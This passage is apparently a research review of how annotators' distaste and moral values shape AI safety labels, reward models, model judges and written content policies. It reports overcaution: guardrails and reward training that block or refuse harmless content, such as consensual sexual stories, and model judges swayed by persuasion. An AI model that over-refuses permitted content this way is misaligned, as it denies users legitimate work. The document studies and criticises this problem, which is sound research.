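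Differences between individual participants accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Two people from the same country could easily disagree more than the average participants from two different countries.

Davani and colleagues then examined whether moral values could explain the regional differences. They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between region and ratings runs through each moral value. Of the six values on the questionnaire, Care and Purity had significant effects, and the effect of Care (0.034 in absolute size) was about five times that of Purity (0.007). When participants from China, who had answered unusually, were excluded, the figures rose to 0.043 and 0.015, and the effect of Care was still about three times that of Purity.

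Care also mattered more than Purity when the researchers compared people within a country. Participants who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while an extra point on Purity was associated with an increase of 0.05. Questionnaire scores run from 1 to 5, so the widest possible gap in Purity would correspond to only 0.2 points on the offensiveness scale, compared with nearly 0.6 for Care.

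Care might explain part of the small Purity effect, because the researchers tested each value separately and the same people may tend to endorse both. But they also averaged over all kinds of comments, which could hide a stronger effect of Purity on vulgar or sexual ones. Participants answered the moral questions after rating the comments, so the comments might have influenced some of their answers.

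The study also compared participants' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier for toxic comments. Its scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of participants who scored higher on Care, by 0.027 for each extra point. The analysis included participants' moral values, but the paper reports a result only for Care, so it doesn't show whether Perspective's scores agree more with the ratings of people who care about Purity.

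Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, returned to the same ratings and sorted participants into six groups by moral profile. For each group, they divided agreement among members by agreement with people outside it, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. If moral values matter more than geography, the ratios for moral groups should be above 1 and higher than those for regions.

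Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, including sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). Only one moral group did, though its ratio was the highest overall (1.46), and another moral group's ratio was well below 1 (0.75). So people from the same region usually shared an outlook more than people with similar moral profiles did. The moral groups were based on all six values combined, so these results can't show the effect of Purity alone.

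People within a region share an outlook even though region explains only 0.7% of the variance. Both can be true because the variance figure reflects how harsh people are on average, while the ratio reflects whether they object to the same comments. People in one region can be no stricter than people elsewhere and still agree on which remarks go too far, as one would expect if norms are local. The shared outlook was weak, however, with the highest agreement inside any group at 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

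Comments that mentioned religious groups or gay and transgender people divided the regions most. One comment, which listed adultery with abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft", asked whether growing American support for adultery changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called it offensive, while majorities in the other four did not. A devout annotator might call it offensive for suggesting that God's law could change, and a gay annotator might do so because it compares same-sex marriage with theft. Annotators could therefore choose the same label to defend something sacred or to defend people.

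### Swearwords and racism

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) came closest to separating distaste from concern for others. The researchers had 641 Americans rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts, including a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but insulted nobody. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as by stating a preference for avoiding Black doctors. The other five were in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans, and were neither vulgar nor racist.

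Hardly anyone is worse off because a stranger swore about mosquito bites, so objections to the vulgar posts are close to pure distaste. The racist posts are different because they demean an identifiable group. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, and the correlations with their offensiveness ratings look like this:

| Participant's attitude | Finds vulgar posts offensive | Finds racist posts offensive |
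|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Conservative politics | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| Insistence on correct English | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Empathy | Not significant | 0.29 |
| Altruism | Not significant | 0.38 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | Not significant | 0.45 |

Traditional participants tended to object more to the swearing and less to the racism, so an annotation team made up mainly of traditionalists might over-block swearing and under-block racism. Empathetic and altruistic participants objected more to the racism, but neither trait made a detectable difference to how they rated the swearing. This suggests that offence at vulgarity is not just another form of concern for others.

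The correlation of 0.25 between traditionalism and offence at vulgarity is modest, with about 6% shared variation, and it rests on five posts. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Traditionalism did not significantly predict how offensive people found posts with ordinary swearwords, but it did for posts with slurs and other vulgar words for social groups (a coefficient of 0.15). The second study was a rougher test because it measured each attitude with a single question, and many of the vulgar posts were also racist or in African American English.

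Traditionalism is also distinct from disgust. The scale measures how much people value obedience, self-restraint, respect for parents and elders, and customs. Someone could call a swearword disrespectful without feeling disgust. The researchers asked whether posts were "toxic/hateful/disrespectful or offensive", so a participant who disliked swearing answered accurately by saying so.

Posts in African American English are a second example of people objecting to something harmless. In the larger set of posts, conservative participants rated them more offensive and more racist, and traditionalists rated them more offensive. Some of these posts also contained vulgar words, which may explain part of the effect. Participants' race made no significant difference. In a small test, Perspective's scores for these posts correlated more strongly with traditionalists' racism ratings than with other participants'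 ratings, by 0.10. A parochial norm about proper English could lead to over-blocking of Black users, whether or not anyone feels disgust.

### Demographic groups and individual annotators

Companies can learn an annotator's age or country much more easily than their moral values, so many studies compare demographic groups. Lora Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset in 2023 to study disagreement about chatbot safety. One version has 990 conversations, each with about 52 ratings, and 119 raters from the United States and India.

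*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalyses DICES and seven other datasets, including D3CODE. It measures how much raters differ in overall severity, and how much of that variation is explained by demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) and by "cultural zone", which groups countries by their residents' answers in the World Values Survey and by shared history.

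| What people rated | Differences between raters explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (DICES) | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Raters' own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Safety of AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Toxic comments | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
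| Hate speech | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Demographics and culture each explain about 5% of the differences between raters on average, which leaves most of the differences unexplained. Knowing that an annotator is a young woman from India therefore does little to predict how strict she will be. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which raters' individual habits or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did. In 2023 work that *D3CODE* discusses, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues went further and argued against modelling annotators as members of groups. They called this an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that individuals resemble their group's average.

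The group averages do differ, though. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators rated how harmful or offensive they personally found images on a scale from 0 to 4. Black annotators gave an average score of 1.09, compared with 0.70 for White annotators, and women averaged 0.98, compared with 0.77 for men. When the same people estimated how others would react, the racial gap fell from 0.39 to 0.19 and the gender gap from 0.21 to 0.08.

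A particular aversion to sexual images doesn't explain why women gave higher scores, though many of the images sexualised women. Wang and colleagues compared the gap between women's two scores with the gap between men's, first for all the images and then without 350 sexual and gender-related ones. The difference between women and men hardly changed. The usual pattern reversed in a few cases. For one prompt containing a racial slur, every non-Black annotator called the resulting image unsafe and every Black annotator called it safe.

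In the study by Li and colleagues, people who had seen more online abuse or used social media more often gave higher severity ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race and the importance of religion had no significant effect on overall severity ratings. The education result resembles a finding from the 1993 interviews, in which students were less willing than other adults to condemn offensive acts. But Li and colleagues found it across all kinds of prompts, so it may be unrelated to disgust.

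Small differences between groups can still change the final label on borderline content. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four cultural groups, according to whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values and towards "survival" (economic and physical security) or "self-expression". They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably call unsafe. They found 130 among the 990 conversations in DICES, and in 107 of those the objecting group was the one with traditional and survival values. Such items made up roughly 10% of most of the datasets. An annotation team without the dissenting group would label these items safe, and a mixed team might too, depending on how developers combine the votes.

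The 10% figure depends on a broad definition of "unsafe", since for most datasets the researchers counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe. They also required only a better than even chance that a single group differed from the others. When they raised that requirement to 70%, the rate dropped to about 3%.

Their examples have more to do with parochial norms than with physical revulsion. A comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offended all five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values, and none of the eight from countries with secular and self-expression values. Another comment, which congratulated Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality", seemed harmful to 11 of 15 raters in the secular, self-expression group, but to only one of five in the group with secular and survival values. If the other four shared the hostility to gay people expressed in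 the comment, aversion made them less likely to notice harm. But nobody recorded their reasons, and five people are too few to represent a culture.

### Is it disgust, or concern for others?

These studies provide decent evidence that moral values affect labels, but only weak evidence that disgust does. None of them measured how easily annotators feel disgust. The closest measure they include is Purity, which is a poor substitute because Landy and Goodwin found that disgust affects judgements of Purity violations no more than it affects other moral judgements.

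The cross-cultural ratings are some evidence against disgust being a major influence, because Care predicted offence nearly three times as strongly as Purity did. However, Davani and colleagues chose comments that were contentious, mentioned social groups or expressed moral views. They did not look for sexual or gory material, where Purity ought to matter most. The images that Wang and colleagues used included such material, and Purity had about the same coefficient as Care in that study. But that result relies on GPT-4o's unreliable coding and on a question that mixed harm with offence.

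There is better evidence that labels reflect something other than concern for others. Sap and colleagues found that traditionalists object to swearing and empathetic people to racism. Li and colleagues, who used different participants and materials and asked only about harm, found a similar division. People who value authority gave relatively more weight to sexual content, while people who value the welfare of others gave more to child harm and fairness. But respect for authority and convention would explain both results at least as well as disgust would, and in the study that measured Purity, Purity was not the trait associated with higher ratings of sexual content.

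The *PLURIHARMS* data could support a more direct test. Li and colleagues recorded a separate Purity score for each participant before merging it into a factor, and all 100 participants rated the same 150 prompts. Researchers could therefore check whether people with high Purity scores rate sexual prompts as more harmful than others do, after accounting for their Care scores and general strictness. With only 100 participants, a null result would not rule out a small effect.

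## How do disputed labels end up shaping a trained model?

When annotators disagree about a piece of content, developers usually still train the model on a single label. How they choose that label determines whether one annotator's distaste affects what the model learns. The best way to choose it depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for conflicting labels. First, some annotators misunderstand the task. In many datasets, they see a user's prompt with a chatbot's answer and are supposed to label only the answer, but they may react to the prompt. Second, the policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. Third, annotators may understand both the task and the policy but hold different values. Mistakes call for better training, ambiguous policies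 need rewriting, and conflicts of values require a decision about whose view should count.

Distaste could contribute to any of these. An annotator revolted by a prompt may overlook that the chatbot refused it, and a vague word such as "inappropriate" leaves annotators room to judge by their feelings. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

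Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers therefore work out each annotator's rules from the labels alone and call the result an annotator policy model.

To build a vocabulary of concepts, the researchers first had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a widely used collection of prompts and chatbot answers. They then removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. Software then marks the concepts present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts are supposed to describe the text without judging it, although the list includes "offensive content", which is hard to apply without making a judgment.

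Next they fit a simple rule model to each annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight and labels a text unsafe if the total passes a threshold. Another checks for combinations, such as a mention of buying drugs together with a mention of security. In both versions, a text is safe by default, and a concept can only count against it. The rule models reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels given by five language models acting as annotators.

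The researchers can then compare two annotators by listing the rules that one has and the other lacks. To test this, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the comparison correctly identified the difference.

The last step tests whether the rules reflect what the annotator relies on. GPT-4o edits an unsafe text to remove the concepts that led the rule model to label it unsafe, and the original annotator labels the new version. If the annotator's label changes too, the rule was probably right. The rule model's labels matched the annotator's on most of the edited texts. Some edits were useless, however, because GPT-4o only added a note saying that the text was fictional.

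### What the rules reveal

Oesterling and colleagues asked model judges to classify answers from BeaverTails as safe or unsafe, without giving them a policy to follow. Every pair of judges disagreed on between 10% and 20% of the answers. The answers came from a category covering drugs, weapons and banned substances, which is mostly not disgusting, so disgust can't explain much of the disagreement.

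The paper lists nine BeaverTails items that split the judges almost evenly. They include questions about driving with a stuck seatbelt, bribing a football referee and making a floor slippery. Two are sexual. In one, a user asks for common sexual positions and the chatbot names four. It is unclear who this would hurt, and the original dataset labels it "safe". Oesterling and colleagues attribute the split to different views of sexual content. If some of the judges had learned a distaste for the subject, it didn't affect the final label. In the other sexual item, the user makes a crude request and the chatbot refuses. A refusal harms nobody, so the judges that called it unsafe were probably reacting to the user's words.

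The fitted weights offer a more systematic check. For GPT-4o's labels on a second dataset, WildGuardMix, "sexual exploitation" had a weight of 0.60, while "sexual content" had 0.09 and "sexual behaviour" 0.05. The labels therefore seem to have depended much more on whether someone was exploited than on whether the text was sexual, which is evidence against a strong sexual taboo in this judge. But "offensive content" had the largest weight, 1.39, and that weight could partly reflect distaste for sex.

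Oesterling and colleagues also applied the method to people, using the smaller version of DICES, in which 123 annotators rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators had misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear on both points. None of these patterns has much to do with disgust, but the researchers caution that the rule models show only what annotators object to, not why they object.

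### What a majority vote erases

Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule model to the majority verdict and compared it with models for each demographic group. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the majority's labels would leave out these objections. Majority voting removed more of the objections from older annotators, men, people of colour and those with less education than from Gen Z, women, White people and college graduates, each of which was the largest group in its category.

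The objections the paper describes mostly concern misinformation and advice. Millennials, unlike older annotators, disliked it when a chatbot gently changed the subject after a user claimed that the Earth is flat. College graduates objected when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Comparing groups of annotators in this way can reveal a real harm that most annotators missed.

They are less suited to finding over-blocking. The comparison with the majority counts only cases where a group called something unsafe and the majority disagreed, so it would miss a tolerant minority outvoted by a squeamish majority. The researchers suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that an objection from any group is enough to label content unsafe. That would catch more overlooked harms, but it would also add every group's taboos to the rules.

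Experts can overrule the majority as well. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, used the same 350 conversations to compare ordinary annotators with trust-and-safety specialists, the professionals who typically write the labelling rules. After dropping 19 annotators with unreliable answers, they had 104 left. The majority of these disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations, and the experts were nearly always the stricter side:

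| | Experts said safe | Experts said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority said safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority said unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts' reasons don't suggest squeamishness. They cited bias over inherited characteristics such as race in 24.6% of conversations, compared with 11.6% for the crowd, and bias over gender or sexuality in 11.5%, compared with 2.8%. They also knew their institution's policies. When a user described setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, the experts marked the conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. That label may be over-blocking, but nothing in the conversation is disgusting.

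The crowd and the experts agreed most on violence and gore, with a correlation of about 0.96, though few conversations covered this topic. They differed more on sexual content, sexism and religion. The high agreement on gore doesn't rule out disgust, since both groups may have felt the same revulsion. The dataset has no information about who the experts were, so nobody can check whether their backgrounds affected their labels.

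Companies often test annotators' accuracy against a small set of expert labels. If the experts labeled the fireworks harmful, an annotator who sees no harm in them looks careless and may lose the work. The opinions of a few policy writers can therefore spread through a much larger set of labels, even if the annotators still disagree with them.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared taboo

A simple model shows what voting can and can't fix. Suppose that an annotator gives each item a score made up as follows:

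score = harm + (sensitivity × disgustingness) + noise

Harm and disgustingness are properties of the item. Sensitivity is how much the annotator lets disgust count as harm, with zero meaning not at all. Noise covers mistakes and passing moods.

Take an invented example in which scores above 0.5 count as harmful and the noise is zero. A story about a consensual fetish has a harm of 0.1 and a disgustingness of 0.8. Five annotators score it:

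| Annotator | Sensitivity | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.26 | Safe |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 | Safe |
| C | 0.6 | 0.58 | Harmful |
| D | 0.7 | 0.66 | Harmful |
| E | 0.9 | 0.82 | Harmful |

The annotators vote three to two to block the story. They then score a bland fraud message that has a harm of 0.45 and a disgustingness of 0. Because the message isn't disgusting, their sensitivity to disgust doesn't affect their scores, so all five give it 0.45 and call it safe. The fraud message passes even though it is more harmful than the blocked story.

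Moving the cut-off can't correct this, because the story wrongly scores higher than the fraud for most of the annotators. At 0.4 the annotators would catch the fraud, but they would also condemn the story by four votes to one. At 0.6 they would allow the story but still miss the fraud.

Hiring more people from the same pool doesn't help either, because averaging reduces individual noise but not the bias they share. Suppose one annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over five annotators reduces this to about 0.09, and over 500 to about 0.009. But the average sensitivity in the pool is 0.56, so disgust adds 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.45, to the story's average score however many annotators there are.

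In a vote, annotator C decides whether the story passes, because C has the middle sensitivity. If C's sensitivity were 0.45 instead of 0.6, C would give the story 0.46 and it would pass, no matter how disgusted D and E were. Making the pool more varied might therefore change the result even when making it bigger wouldn't.

The example also shows why agreement between annotators can mislead. If all five had a sensitivity of 0.6, they would all score the story 0.58 and condemn it. Researchers who looked for differences between annotators would find none. The small differences in *PLURIHARMS* therefore don't show how much distaste, if any, all the participants shared.

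All these numbers are made up, and real sensitivities may be close to zero. In the model, annotators' errors are also random and cancel out in a large sample. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that real inconsistency isn't random. Annotators sometimes have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. In two datasets, including *PLURIHARMS*, the researchers found that inconsistent annotators erred in a systematic direction. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. *PLURIHARMS* contains a high share of borderline prompts, whose verdicts change more easily than most. Still, careless answers can evidently shift labels a good deal, and developers could mistake the result for moral disagreement.

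### From labels to classifiers and rewards

A guardrail classifier learns to predict the final label from the text. If fetish stories in its training data are labeled "harmful", it will block similar stories, including some that no annotator saw. The training data doesn't include the annotators' votes behind each label unless developers supply them. A classifier can also be stricter than people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators reviewing a sample of sentences would have kept 91.3% of what guardrails flagged. The annotators' disgust can't easily explain that gap.

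Labels influence a chatbot's answers more directly through a reward model, which learns from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

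The predicted probability that an annotator will choose one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, while a gap of 0.41 gives the higher-reward response 60% and a gap of 1.39 gives it 80%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the five annotators from the example choose between the fetish story and a polite refusal, and the three who found the story harmful prefer the refusal. If the developers keep all five choices, the best fit is a gap of 0.41 in favour of refusing. If they keep only the majority's choice, they record a single win for the refusal, just as they would if the vote had been unanimous. The fit then keeps improving as the gap widens, and only other examples or the end of training will limit the gap.

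Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as standard practice to train on the majority's label and to drop or down-weight items that cause a lot of disagreement. Dropping contested items would keep the story's label out of training, because the annotators were nearly tied, but a story that disgusted all five would still be used.

Developers next train the chatbot to earn higher rewards without straying too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

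new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how strongly training favours reward over the original behaviour. Suppose the original chatbot wrote the fetish story 80% of the time and refused 20% of the time. With a gap of 0.41 and a β of 5, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 7.6, and the chatbot now refuses roughly two times in three. A slight preference among annotators can become the model's usual behaviour. (The β here is invented too, and a smaller one would have less effect.)

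### Do reward models have a sexual taboo?

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences in ten publicly available reward models. They asked what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever, and had each model score thousands of possible answers. For comparison they used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had ranked the same items by choosing between pairs. Some of the largest differences involved sex:

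| Item | Rank given by people | Average rank given by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

These ranks are out of more than 7,000. The fall in rank for sex fits the idea that annotators' distaste reached the reward models, but the rest of the table makes this less certain. Electronics, which hardly anyone considers taboo, fell about twice as many places as sex, though fewer than human sexual activity. The website's users also weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures.

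Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is responsible. Sexual words and the names of minority groups probably appear often in the answers annotators reject, and a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves. The low rank of "Black people" would then be a by-product of attempts to stop racist answers. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't examine the training data to test it.

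Their search for the lowest-scoring short answers to questions about the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever also supports this, because "Jews" turned up in the results for both. A reward model that had learned simple hostility should have scored the word highly as an answer to the question about the worst thing, so the low scores for both look more like avoidance. A similar check on "sex" would help show whether reward models have learned disapproval of it or just caution.

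Some of a reward model's values predate any annotator's work, because developers normally build it on an existing language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared reward models based on Google's Gemma with others based on Meta's Llama. Given a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based models ranked words associated with sanctity (another name for Purity), care and loyalty higher than the Llama-based models did, and words for fairness and authority lower.

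The sanctity result is hard to interpret, because the Gemma group also ranked sanctity words higher as answers to questions about the worst thing ever. The group may just use religious and bodily vocabulary more readily.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical preference data. They tracked a different contrast, between words for personal achievement and words for relationships. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed after that many. The experiment did not measure sanctity, but if the same pattern holds there, annotators' labels would only partly override whatever attitude to Purity a model had learned from its original text.

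This work establishes that reward models treat sexual words unusually and that their values depend partly on the underlying language model. It did not measure the annotators' disgust, so it is still a guess that an annotator's revulsion leads to a lower reward.

### Model judges

When a developer replaces five annotators with one model judge, the labels reflect one set of sensitivities instead of five, and asking the same judge again doesn't bring the others back. Model judges now grade answers during training as well as label data, so any bias they have can enter at several points.

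Most of the evidence suggests that models do not give too much weight to Purity, also called sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, which a representative sample of Americans had already rated for wrongness. One involved a man having sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, much like the story in the 1993 interviews. On average, the models rated violations of sanctity less severely than the Americans did, and violations of care and fairness more severely. Larger and more capable models tended to be further from the human ratings. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) found something similar for models that process images, which did better at moral judgements about care and fairness than about sanctity.

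Replacing people with models should reduce the influence of Purity if these judgements carry over to labelling, but they may not. Kirgis asked how wrong an act was, while a model judge has to decide whether a text about it is harmful or breaks a policy. Most of the models tested were also at least a generation old by late 2026.

Disgust can still affect models when researchers induce it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards disgust, which made them condemn behaviour more harshly in stories about harm and fairness as well as Purity. The models still treated more harmful acts as worse. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant negative text also made models more likely to call other people's behaviour wrong. The average increase for one small model, Qwen-3-4B, was over 20%.

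These effects look larger than the almost non-existent spillover that Landy and Goodwin found in people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotions generally led models to rate acts as more acceptable and negative emotions led them to rate acts as less acceptable, whereas a small group of human annotators responded much more variably. A model that judges several items together might therefore let a revolting one affect its rating of the next. Developers can avoid this fairly easily by presenting each item separately.

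A more relevant weakness for harm taxonomies is that model judges rely too heavily on how a text sounds. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models apply three criteria separately: whether a text used crude or offensive wording, whether its writer intended harm, and whether it gave usable instructions for causing harm. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language, even though the wording criterion excluded it. They also missed hostile intent and dangerous instructions.

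In a collection of social media comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke the rule on wording but only 33% of those with harmful intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% and 25%, respectively. Llama 3.1 did better on intent, at 62%. Yet all four models had looked reasonably accurate when scored against the original labels, which mix the criteria. This resembles the invented example, with the crude text blocked and the polite fraud let through.

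Crude wording isn't the same as disgust, however, and the "correct" answers in this test were approximate. GPT-4.1 rated features of each text, and Zhang and colleagues used fixed cut-offs to convert the ratings into labels. These labels matched an existing human-labelled dataset 86% of the time for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for instructions. Some of the apparent failures on intent may therefore be errors by GPT-4.1.

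Together with Kirgis's results, these findings suggest that model judges react to words more than to violations of Purity. A judge might rate the man with the chicken less harshly than most Americans do and still flag a text for the words used to describe him. The user's story gets blocked either way, but the developer's remedy is different, because a judge that reacts to words needs training examples of harmless text in crude language and harmful text in polite language.

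Model judges also vary in how well they match people. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), model judges and trained human annotators decided which of two answers was safer. Agreement ranged from 47% to 78% depending on the category, and guessing would have given about 50%. In most categories, the human label was the majority vote of three annotators, so two who shared an aversion could decide it.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models as judges on items chosen to be difficult. Their verdicts changed only 2–9% of the time after trivial changes such as repeating the question, but 62–91% of the time when another model tried to persuade them over ten turns. Where a correct answer was known, persuasion usually made the verdicts worse. The most effective way to begin was to tell the judge that three independent reviewers disagreed. If developers show a judge the earlier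 human votes, a taboo shared by those annotators might carry extra weight for the same reason, though the study didn't test this.

Because a model judge is consistent, it will apply even a slight bias against sexual language to every item, whereas the errors a person makes when tired or distracted partly cancel out. Using several model judges helps only if their biases differ.

### Written principles

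Some developers use written principles in place of most individual labels. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses a list of principles to choose between possible answers, and the developer trains the chatbot on those choices. The policy writer's wording can therefore affect a huge number of comparisons that no annotator has judged.

Vague principles leave their interpretation to the model. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which people with different values would apply differently. A rule against "distasteful" answers would depend even more on what the model had learned about taste.

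Precise principles can also encode distaste. The definition of sexually explicit content in *Safer or Luckier?* covers non-educational sexual acts and arousing descriptions "regardless of consent". A judge that follows it will treat the consensual fetish story the same as a story about rape, even if its sensitivity to disgust is zero. *AILuminate*, by contrast, accepts answers that encourage consensual sex, provided they aren't pornographic, and instructs annotators to assume benign intent when an item is truly ambiguous. In the scoring example, that instruction raises the cut-off for doubtful cases, which would protect some harmless stories but also let more polite frauds through.

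## Where do written safety policies treat distasteful content as harmful, and why?

A policy writer who bans sexual descriptions "regardless of consent" has decided that a story about consensual sex between adults is harmful before any annotator reads it. Few policies are this explicit, but many have the same effect because they define sexual content by its subject and don't mention consent.

Egal and Taskin, who found no category for a child reporting abuse, also reprinted the definitions they had coded. The table below shows whether each sexual, violent or "offensive" definition names a victim, whether it specifies how the content leads to damage, whether consent matters, and whether context matters. The definitions come from Meta's guardrail classifier Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Nvidia's Aegis, Google's ShieldGemma classifier and Gemini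 filters, and *AILuminate*.

| Category | Definition, in short | Victim? | Route to damage? | Consent? | Context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: sex-related crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses such a crime | Implied | Yes | Through the law | Mere description passes |
| Llama Guard: sexual content | Contains erotica | No | No | No | No |
| Llama Guard: hate | Demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics | Yes | Partly | – | No |
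| OpenAI: sexual | Meant to arouse | No | No | No | Purpose counts |
| OpenAI: sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: graphic violence | Depicts death, violence or injury in graphic detail | Only within the text | No | No | No |
| Azure: sexual | Language about genitals, romantic relationships and sexual acts | No | No | No | No |
| Azure: violence | Language about actions intended to hurt or kill | Only within the text | No | No | No |
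| Aegis: sexual | Explicit or erotic conversation, or encouragement of sexual activity | No | No | No | No |
| Aegis: violence | Helps plan or encourages violence, or contains vivid violent imagery | Partly | Not for imagery | No | No |
| Aegis: profanity | Swear words and other obscene language | No | No | – | No |
| ShieldGemma: sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or other lewd content | No | No | No | No |
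| Gemini: hate speech | Rude, disrespectful or profane content | No | No | – | No |
| *AILuminate*: sexual content | Pornography or erotic chat | No | No | Not for pornography | Operators can switch it off |

These are summary definitions, and the full policies can be less strict. Azure, for example, grades content by severity, so a love poem that falls under "romantic relationships" needn't be blocked.

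None of the definitions of ordinary sexual content mentions a victim or explains how anyone gets hurt. Llama Guard, like *AILuminate*, allows answers that describe sex-related crimes, but its rule on sexual content prohibits any erotica. The rule on crimes concerns what a reader might do, while the rule on erotica treats the text itself as the problem. OpenAI's category for graphic violence also treats the text itself as the problem, and would cover an honest description of a battlefield.

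Distaste could explain this pattern, but other parts of the lists cast doubt on that explanation. Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category covers any answer containing specialised financial, medical or legal advice, whether or not the advice is sound. Tax advice doesn't disgust people, so policy writers evidently ban whole subjects for other reasons, in this case probably fear of liability.

Some of the vocabulary, such as "lewd" and "obscene," expresses disapproval as well as describing something, and a policy writer who only wanted to identify sexual acts wouldn't need either word. But both are standard terms in American law, and a policy writer may have copied them without much thought. Google's definition of hate speech is odder, because the term names a serious harm to groups of people but the definition describes bad manners. By that wording, the complaint about mosquito bites in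 the study by Sap and colleagues would be hate speech.

Policy writers can base a rule about sexual content on the interests of the person it protects. KORA, a child-safety benchmark in the same audit, covers sexual material that goes beyond "a child's developmental readiness". AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks that Yi Zeng and colleagues compiled from government regulations and company policies, lists non-consensual nudity separately from erotica and other adult content, so a developer can adopt the entry on non-consensual nudity, which has a clear victim, and leave out the others.

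### The "Sexual Harm" policy in *SAGE*

*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Microsoft for testing chatbots. One language model plays a user who tries to draw out harmful answers over several turns, and GPT-4o then checks the conversation against a written policy. People supply only the policy and a description of the chatbot, so the policy's wording largely determines what counts as a failure.

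The policy on "Sexual Harm" covers language that may be "arousing, erotic, violent, or illegal". It lists erotic stories with sex slavery and child abuse, and it includes descriptions of sexual activity "with or without consent". Under the last heading, "Non-Arousing Contexts", its examples of possibly harmful language are a casual joke and a discussion of sexual health in an educational setting.

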